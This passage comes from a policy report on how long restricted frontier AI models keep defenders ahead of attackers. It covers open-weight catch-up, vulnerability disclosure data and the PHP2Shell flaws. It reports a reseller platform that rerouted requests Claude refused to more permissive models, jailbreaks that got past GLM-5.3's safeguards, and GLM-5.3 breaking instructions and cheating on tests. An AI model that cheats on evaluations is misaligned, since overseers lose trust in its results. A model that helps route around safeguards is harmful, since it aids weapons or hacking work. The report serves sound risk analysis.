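| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Work went ahead largely unhindered |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Work went ahead largely unhindered, and the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in reports |

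The bird flu case is the best evidence here that restricting access can reduce the help an attacker gets. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model could have given. It credits its filters with keeping the work on weak models. However, Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't examine the messages.

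In the two toxin cases, the filter worked as designed. Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to block experts designing new molecules that might become medicines. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. But the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a similar scientist in a country that Anthropic serves might well pass its checks.

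Nobody has shown that any of these researchers wanted to build a weapon, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's published evidence supports its more cautious wording. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, notes that the findings met some scepticism.

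### Where refused attackers go

The chikungunya requests came through a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, so Claude's refusals affected only which company's model answered. The operator also wrote a test to check that the kinds of requests Claude normally refuses never reached it.

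Attackers commonly move between models even when none has refused a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese military researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences and ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. The researcher could have kept using that model after losing access to Claude.

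Attackers can also turn to stolen accounts. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key is less useful for reaching a restricted model if the developer ties access to particular people and devices, but it works well for the general models that many attackers find good enough.

Restriction can still help when attackers switch, as long as their second choice is worse. Suppose that 900 casual and 100 determined attackers want to use a model, and that each determined attacker would do 50 times as much harm as a casual one. Restriction deters 80% of the casual attackers and leaves the rest unaffected. All the determined attackers switch to a substitute. Counting the harm from one casual attacker as 1, the totals would be:

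| | Attackers still using AI | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| Restriction, with a substitute 90% as useful | 280 | 4,680 |
| Restriction, with a substitute half as useful | 280 | 2,680 |

These invented numbers show why counting attackers can mislead. Restriction cuts the number of attackers by 72% in both cases, but it cuts harm by only 21% with the better substitute and 55% with the worse one. If casual attackers could do more damage, as the 832-account study suggests they increasingly can, deterring them would account for more of the benefit.

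A developer can make its own model harder to misuse, but the quality of the substitutes available to an attacker depends on what other companies sell or publish and how well they guard it. Anthropic shared its findings about the chikungunya platform with the other affected laboratories, which could then close the accounts on their own services, but nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that an attacker has already downloaded.

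## How long the defenders' lead lasts

The value of restricting a model depends on how good an attacker's best alternative is, and the alternatives keep improving. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nothing an attacker could buy or download was as good at writing exploits. By the end of September, Anthropic's researchers thought a comparable model was available to download. The defenders' lead had lasted between less than a day and about five months, depending on which attackers and abilities one counts.

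### Three ways a lead can end

The defenders' lead ends when attackers get the restricted model or one about as good. The restricted model can leak through a misused login or a copy of its weights. A rival company can also release a comparable model, or somebody can publish the weights of one. The lead lasts only until the first of these happens, so another company's release can end it even if the developer guards its own model perfectly.

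How much of their lead defenders lose also depends on how attackers get access to the capability. A leaked login helps only the people who have it, and only until the developer revokes it. A rival developer's hosted model reaches far more people, including more defenders, but usually with refusals and monitoring. If weights are published, defenders permanently lose their lead over anyone with enough hardware to run the model.

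Distillation can also speed up open release. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned that companies can distil a stronger model and then publish the copy without the original's safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed a trend visible for nearly two years, which would mean that other developers could reach similar capabilities without copying. His clearest example is a software engineering test on which researchers had forecast a score of 87% for early 2026 and Mythos scored 93%.

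Tests of hacking ability fit his argument less well. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, both models beat the projections of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Rivals may find such a jump harder to match than progress along the projected trend, although OpenAI made a similar jump within weeks.

### Mythos Preview after 7 April

Members of a private forum reportedly gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a contractor's environment on launch day. If that ended the defenders' lead, only the launch partners, who had already used the model for several weeks, ever had one. But these hobbyists apparently used it to build simple websites, so defenders may still have had a lead over would-be attackers.

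OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, but according to later figures, it finished 3, the same as Mythos. With so few attempts, a difference of one would have meant little.

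GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. Which model did better is uncertain, because Mosk cites an AISI figure of 73% for Mythos. On these tests, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about two weeks. The defenders' lead over attackers probably lasted longer, because ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with safeguards against this kind of work.

Open-weight models took months rather than weeks to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed models. One was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the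 network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

That gives a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Adding four to seven months to the Mythos announcement gives a date between August and November 2026. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 with the Opus models, which came before the April jump, so it did not test that forecast. It warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

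### Why the answer depends on the test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several of these models on the same two sets of problems. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible steps it achieves, from crashing the program to running any code it likes. CTF Archive consists of hard puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, out of 100:

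| Model | ExploitBench | CTF Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos no longer led its best rival, GPT-5.5, on the puzzles, but it was still well ahead on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, though the difference could be chance. GLM-5.2 trailed on both tests. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so their scores are closer to what an approved user could get than to what the public could.

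Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers one reason why people disagreed about Mythos. Many of the tests first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly too easy for both models, so both scored close to full marks and the results couldn't show which was better. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed the difference. Some early doubters had also judged an older, less capable version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic released in April.

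A similar dispute over open weights began in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had already closed the gap. A test by the security company Semgrep, described in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, gave this some support. Models looked for places where a program lets one user open another user's records, and GLM-5.2 scored 39%, slightly above two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool. But finding such mistakes is much easier than turning a browser flaw into a working attack, and CAISI's figures show that GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos at that. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW, a company that automates penetration tests, said that GLM-5.2 wasn't the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out six months earlier.

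Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, had even more uneven abilities. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network but would struggle to write a strong browser exploit. A small council might therefore lose its lead months before a browser maker, which is much better prepared.

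A success rate of 1 in 10 also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 needs three attempts for about the same chance. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the two open-weight models it tested, a run cost about $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). On a real network, however, failed attempts might alert defenders, which The Last Ones does not include.

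### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, but let selected security partners use it in the meantime. Those partners therefore had a lead of about two weeks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came close behind them on ExploitBench.

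GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight high-end chips. The recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 chips. A criminal group could rent a single eight-chip server fairly easily.

GLM-5.3's weights were released a little under five months after the Mythos announcement. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. Anthropic had expected in late May that models like Mythos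 Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, but by its own account they arrived in little more than three.

Anthropic has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look dangerous, particularly one it accuses of copying Claude. But Lambert (2026), who has long criticised alarm about open weights, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Their agreement is better evidence than either opinion alone.

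Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests, on which GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the end of August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so on that index the defenders' lead may not have ended completely. The result is also not evidence that the lag kept shrinking after AISI measured it at four to seven months, although the two organisations use different methods.

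The lag also varies by subject. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on hacking but six months behind in general ability, which suggests that open-weight developers had caught up faster in hacking than in other areas.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may use shortcuts that it may not find in a real network. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete multistage attacks, but that the model also broke instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers.

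The best practical evidence that the lead had ended comes from an experiment at Epoch AI, which Lambert describes. Its staff used GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download, to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any visitor using the widely used Firefox browser. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page.

It is less clear how the end of the lead affected the number of attacks. A few weeks before his October article, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed since the release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Disclosures of serious flaws in popular software then surged, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his earlier view but is now nervous about it. Neither the surge nor the quiet weeks before it show whether attackers were using GLM-5.3, because defenders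 may have found the disclosed flaws first and break-ins often take months to discover.

### From GPT-2 to Astra

The cases below use different yardsticks, so they show a rough direction rather than a precise trend.

| Case | How long others took |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, announced in February 2019 | 264 days until OpenAI published the full weights. A student replica came sooner. |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months behind closed models on hacking tasks |
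| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking tasks |
| Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 | Same day for a few outsiders, 16 days for GPT-5.5 on some tests, and just under 5 months for GLM-5.3 on Anthropic's account |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 | No publicly known leak or open-weight match by early December |

The difference between the nine months for GPT-2 and the five for Mythos is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI chose when to end the first period and Anthropic had no control over the second. AISI's figures show the clearest change. They come from one organisation testing in a similar way, but they cover only a handful of models.

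A shorter lag in months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best models can. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research of 5.7 months for both the doubling time and the open-weight lag, which would mean open-weight models can handle tasks half as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

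Astra may have opened a new lead. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better protection than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

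AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is still striking because a model from the same company and the same year had failed completely. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. This forecast is an extrapolation, and AISI's warning about predicting jumps applies to it too.

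Restriction gave defenders a much smaller lead in a November test by the evaluation company Vals. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story, reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved users, completed about 81% of the goals in two simulated break-ins, at $17 to $46 an attempt. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%, at $2 to $3 an attempt. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where attackers had to move from one company's network into another's. The restricted model reached 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and DeepSeek reached 21.

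OpenAI released its restricted GPT-6 Cyber the same month. As long as developers keep producing stronger restricted models, approved defenders can stay several months ahead of what anyone can download. But an attacker with a good enough open-weight model can now find any unrepaired flaw that Mythos could have found in April.

### The chance of being protected in time

A lead helps only if defenders finish their repairs before it ends. Commey compares release policies, including one that gives chosen defenders the model first, and derives the probability that those defenders finish in time.

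Suppose a chosen organisation is equally likely to finish deploying its protection at any moment, at a rate of μ per year, so deployment takes 1/μ years on average. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, independently of what the organisation does. The restricted period lasts τ years, after which everybody gets the model.

The chance that the organisation finishes in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*) d*t*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that it finishes at that moment and in time, and adding this up over the whole period gives:

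∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the organisation finishes before the attackers if the period never ends. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

Commey's illustrative deployment rate is 2.5 per year, so deployment takes just under five months on average. His rate for attackers is 0.95 per year, which gives an average of about 13 months. With a restricted period of one year, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the bracket is 1 − e^(−3.45), or 0.97. Multiplying the two gives the organisation about a 70% chance of being protected in time.

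Now suppose the model can also leak through one of its recipients, and this adds 2 per year to the attackers' rate, which means an average wait of six months for such a leak. This figure is invented for illustration. It does not come from Commey and is not an estimate of how often models leak. The attackers' total rate becomes 2.95, and the chance of being protected within a year falls to about 0.46.

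| Length of the restricted period | Without the extra leak route | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.46 |

With these rates, a developer gains almost nothing by restricting a model for longer than a year. Preventing leaks or helping its partners deploy repairs faster would do more good. Commey gives a more extreme case, in which defenders have a rate of 0.5 and attackers a rate of 4. The chance of success within a year is then about 0.11, and extending the restriction could not raise it above one in nine.

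His rate of 0.95 for attackers now looks rather low for this kind of model. If they needed five months on average, roughly the time between Mythos and the weights of GLM-5.3, their rate would be 2.4 and the organisation's chance within a year would be about 0.51. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that 0.70 is optimistic.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats access as all or nothing, so it can't represent partial substitutes. For example, an attacker may get GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, or a model like Kimi K3 that can break into a weak network but can't write a strong exploit.

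It also treats any substitute that attackers get as permanent. That is right for stolen weights, but a developer can revoke a stolen login. Anthropic ended the forum members' access to Mythos in April, for example. Adding a rate of 2 for leaks therefore overstates the damage if most leaks are logins that the developer soon notices and revokes.

A constant rate means that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the twentieth. This assumption fits leaks better than open-weight models, which take months to develop. If attackers instead get a substitute after exactly five months, the organisation's chance of finishing first is 1 − e^(−2.5 × 5/12), or about 0.65, compared with 0.51 when the wait is random with the same average. An early leak does so much harm partly because it takes away months that defenders could otherwise have counted on.

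Finally, the formula describes one typical organisation, but some organisations deploy repairs far faster than others. Suppose half have a rate of 4.5, taking under three months on average, and half have a rate of 0.5, taking two years on average. The mean rate is still 2.5, but without the extra leak route, the average chance of being protected within a year falls from 0.70 to about 0.54. The chance is 0.82 for the fast half and only 0.26 for the slow half.

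## What defenders achieve during the lead, and who is left out

A restricted model helps defenders find flaws sooner, but a flaw stays open to attack until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The model speeds up those later steps less, and many of the people who must do them never had access to it.

### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

Whoever receives a report must first confirm that the flaw is real and assess how much damage it allows. The maintainers then write a fix and test that it closes the hole without breaking anything else. A model can help with both stages, but according to The Hacker News, 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, so someone still has to review them.

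Until the repair is ready, the few people who know about the flaw try to keep it secret. Researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish the details. The company then releases a patch, usually with a public entry in the CVE List, the industry's register of known flaws. Users learn from this disclosure what to install, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. Mosk cites research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Each organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch, often after checking that its own programs still work with it.

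Finding flaws faster can simply move the delay to repairing them. For example, a project that can repair 10 flaws a month can keep up with 8 reports a month. If a model raises the number of reports to 40, the backlog grows by 30 a month. After six months it reaches 180, which is a year and a half of work. Repairing the worst flaws first helps, but somebody has to read all the reports to find them.

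In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for flaws that affect many products at once, which Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes in five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a repair. They also have AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice. A hosting company, for example, might test a temporary defence.
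3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

An organisation's place in the notification order would depend on whom it protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers would make the final decision. Early notice, like access to a restricted model, helps organisations prepare but risks leaks. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh preparation against that risk.

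### What changed at the firms with access

The most detailed evidence on how defenders used their lead comes from Mosk, who studied 177,104 software flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. The 13 firms he counts as having access are Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's rules kept those firms out for the whole period. He uses other large firms only for comparisons that end in May, because some of them may have joined in the June expansion.

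Mosk compares growth rather than totals. Suppose a firm with access goes from 20 disclosures a month to 50, while a firm without it goes from 5 to 6. The first grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second by 1.2, so the comparison would attribute a factor of about 2.1 to access. This is right only if both firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. His formula for many firms and months is:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

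*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that become public in a month. Adding 1 allows the formula to include months with none. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes changes common to all firms. Mosk estimates *β*, the effect of access, at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at the firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. The increase is about 36 flaws per firm per month, compared with an average of 29 before the launch.

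Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not mostly minor. The number that an average firm's own staff found rose from about 4 a month to 32. The typical time between reserving a flaw's number in the register and publishing its entry fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests firms were not just releasing reports they had held back.

Repairs were no slower. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, records how long each repair takes, and its data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package free software for users, still took a median of one day to ship repairs after disclosure. But these measures cover only disclosed flaws, so they would miss a growing queue of undisclosed ones inside a company.

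### How well the comparison holds up

Mosk's study is a single-author working paper, and its main comparison covers only the six months after the launch. Two checks support the result. Disclosures at the two groups of firms were not diverging before the partners got access, and repeating the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier shows no effect.

However, Anthropic chose the partners, which were large American firms that might have found more flaws anyway. When Mosk compares them with 26 large firms from outside China, the rise is only about 40% and statistically less certain. The smaller rise may partly reflect timing, because this comparison ends before the largest increases.

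The Chinese firms are also smaller than the partners, and five of them account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a repair is available. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the launch. Because Chinese firms could use domestic AI models, he measures the benefit of Mythos over weaker tools, not over having no AI.

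His figures for individual firms show how uneven the changes were:

| Firm | Access to Mythos | Flaws per month before the launch | Flaws per month, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch partner | 70 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Launch partner | 100 | 592 |
| Apple | Launch partner | 56 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Launch partner | 9 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a launch partner | 28 | 719 |
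| Tenda | Barred as a Chinese firm | 42 | 30 |
| Huawei | Barred as a Chinese firm | 19 | 12 |

Oracle is the hardest case to interpret because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June. If Oracle was one of them, its figures support Mosk's conclusion. If it used other AI tools, its figures suggest that a firm could get a similar increase without Mythos.

Disclosures are also an imperfect measure of discoveries. A firm can fix a flaw without publishing it, so part of the increase could come from firms choosing to publish more. Mosk has no data on whether users installed the patches.

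### Whether attackers achieved less

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure, fell by about 70%. Relative to the large firms outside China, it fell by about 60%.

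These falls don't mean there were fewer attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 4 of the 200 flaws a company discloses each month, or 2%. If the company uses a model to find 200 more that attackers don't know about, the share falls to 1%, but attackers still exploit 4. Similarly, about 6.5 of the flaws the partners disclosed each month were exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

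The result is still somewhat reassuring, since publishing more flaws could have led to more attacks. Public code for exploiting the partners' flaws increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but Mosk found no matching rise in exploitation. His data can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction. The data are especially limited for Chinese products, with only eight flaws exploited within three months in the main comparison. He calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

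The study also cannot yet show whether the partners repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Mosk expects any such benefit to take time to appear, because the zero-days attackers used in the first six months after the launch were largely developed before it.

### 129,000 flaws and no count of repairs

On 6 October Anthropic announced a much larger total. The Hacker News reports that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws had so far received a critical or high severity rating. Anthropic based the count on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

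There appears to be no public figure for how many of the 129,000 the partners have repaired. The closest figure is from late May, when open-source projects had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Those projects had been given little time to make repairs, and the figure doesn't cover companies like Google that repair their own code.

Mosk's estimate implies that 13 of the partners published fewer than 2,000 extra flaws in the same four months. Some of the rest may still have been repaired, because his estimate leaves out about 150 organisations that joined in June, and companies often don't publish flaws in software that only they run. But the gap is large enough that Anthropic should publish the number of repairs too, especially if it uses the total as evidence that the programme protects people.

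Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That is close to the normal rate, since attackers exploit about 1% of all flaws within two or three months of publication, which would be three out of 300.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

October's best-known flaws were in PHP, a programming language that may run 70% of websites. They let an attacker take over some web servers without a password.

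Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) traces the discovery to an audit requested by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language. Calif, a small security company, began work on 30 July using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August one of its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to exploit a weakness that PHP's developers had known about since 2024 but had not managed to fix. OpenAI's researchers found the flaw on the same day. A third team, at Google's security company Wiz, independently found at least one of the two flaws, but accounts differ on whether it found both.

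The developers needed about two months to write the fix because it required major changes to PHP's core. They planned to release it on 22 October, but the security company Chainguard accidentally broke the embargo and details leaked on 20 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after the discovery.

Someone had apparently learned of the flaws even earlier. Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attackers, recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it was unclear how the attacker got the information. Someone who knew about the flaws may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently.

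#### What damage is confirmed

By 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws, but the National Security Agency expected attackers to start soon, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Five days later CISA listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch them. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the web company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and millions afterwards.

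An attempt is not a break-in, though. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, a Czech report whose title notes that nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack, describes mostly scanning and failed attempts to install malware. Later reports need separating in the same way:

| Reported event | What is known |
|---|---|
| Attackers breached a European government | Unit 42, the research team that reported it, withdrew the claim that they had used the PHP flaws |
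| Attackers ran their own code on decoy servers | Two researchers confirmed it, but the servers were set up to make the attack easier |
| Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server | The security company Dream reported it from the attackers' own logs, and has not identified them |
| Government websites in France, the Netherlands and Belgium went offline | Officials took them down as a precaution |

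Dream's report describes the most serious damage. The attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and chose 240 that looked vulnerable. They got into 24 of these and used one to steal login details from a network affiliated with the US government. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* quotes Dream's Kfir Fleischer as saying the flaws were hard to exploit reliably and that the attackers needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control.

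Dream suspects a link to China because of the language of the attackers' prompts, their working hours and the countries they targeted. It also found AI tools among their files, including Claude Code and software set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. But Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* notes that the AI tools' exact role is unclear and that nobody has confirmed a government's involvement.

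More victims may emerge. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed breaches usually surface weeks or months later.

The PHP flaws do not explain everything that happened in "Black October". Silicon Prairies mentions a hacker who claimed to have taken 8.8 million records from Denmark's population registry through a contractor's account, whose password was supposedly "123456". If so, the hacker needed neither a new flaw nor an AI model.

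#### Patches that users did not install

Nearly a week after the release, the scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services that showed a repaired version and 32.5 million that showed a vulnerable one. About 60 million more showed no version. Most updates came on 22 and 23 October, when users upgraded about 4.3 million services each day, and then the rate fell sharply.

The true number of vulnerable services could be lower or higher than 32.5 million. Linux distributions often repair old software without changing the version number, so some services that look vulnerable are safe, and some that hide their version are probably vulnerable. Many users could not simply install the official update because their software was too old. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, though its developers issued limited emergency repairs for some of these.

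#### What the case says about the lead

Defenders found the flaws and wrote a fix before any known successful attack. But the 71 days they had came mostly from keeping the flaws secret, not from restricting a model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model with a publicly available version, and three teams independently found at least part of the problem, so a capable attacker might have found it too.

Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that the flaws would have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to work out how to exploit them. That is hard to rule out, since the weakness had been known for two years, but leaving it alone would have been risky because attackers can use AI for the same search.

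The developers spent most of the 71 days on the repair, so ordinary website owners got almost none of that time. Owners could install the patch only once it was released, when attackers could also learn from it what to look for. The developers had known about the weakness since 2024, and starting the repair earlier would probably have helped more than restricting the model for longer.

### Researchers who moved to other code

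After April, independent researchers without Mythos who searched the partners' code competed with staff who had it. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' code later reported 57% fewer flaws there than he expected from comparable researchers. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and were as likely as before to remain active.

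The drop is small in absolute terms, because most researchers find few flaws. Among the 981 who had done more than half their work on the partners' code, it amounts to about one flaw every two years. Some of the drop may continue an earlier trend. But the move probably helped companies outside Glasswing, since more people were searching their code.

Mosk did not measure how the researchers' income changed. A researcher who finds as many flaws as before could still earn less if companies pay less for each one, and Mosk sees signs that they do.

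Total reports from outsiders to the partner firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit for a flaw in 2024. Publicly available AI models may have helped these people get started.

### Maintainers without enough staff

The PHP Foundation's experience shows that getting access to a model can be easier than handling the work that follows. It got help from Calif and OpenAI without having to run an audit itself. But its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee and works with 14 contractors, most of them part-time. She told Reuters that proposed code changes had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times).

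Barron responded by asking for money, calling PHP "incredibly under-funded" given how many companies and governments depend on it. Funding had already helped this repair by letting several people work on it full time. More money might also have prevented the emergency, since work on the 2024 weakness had repeatedly stalled.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security tools for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The subsidy could help a hospital find weaknesses in its network, but it would do less for a software maintainer who already has more reports than she can read, unless somebody also pays for her time.

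### Firms and governments in other countries

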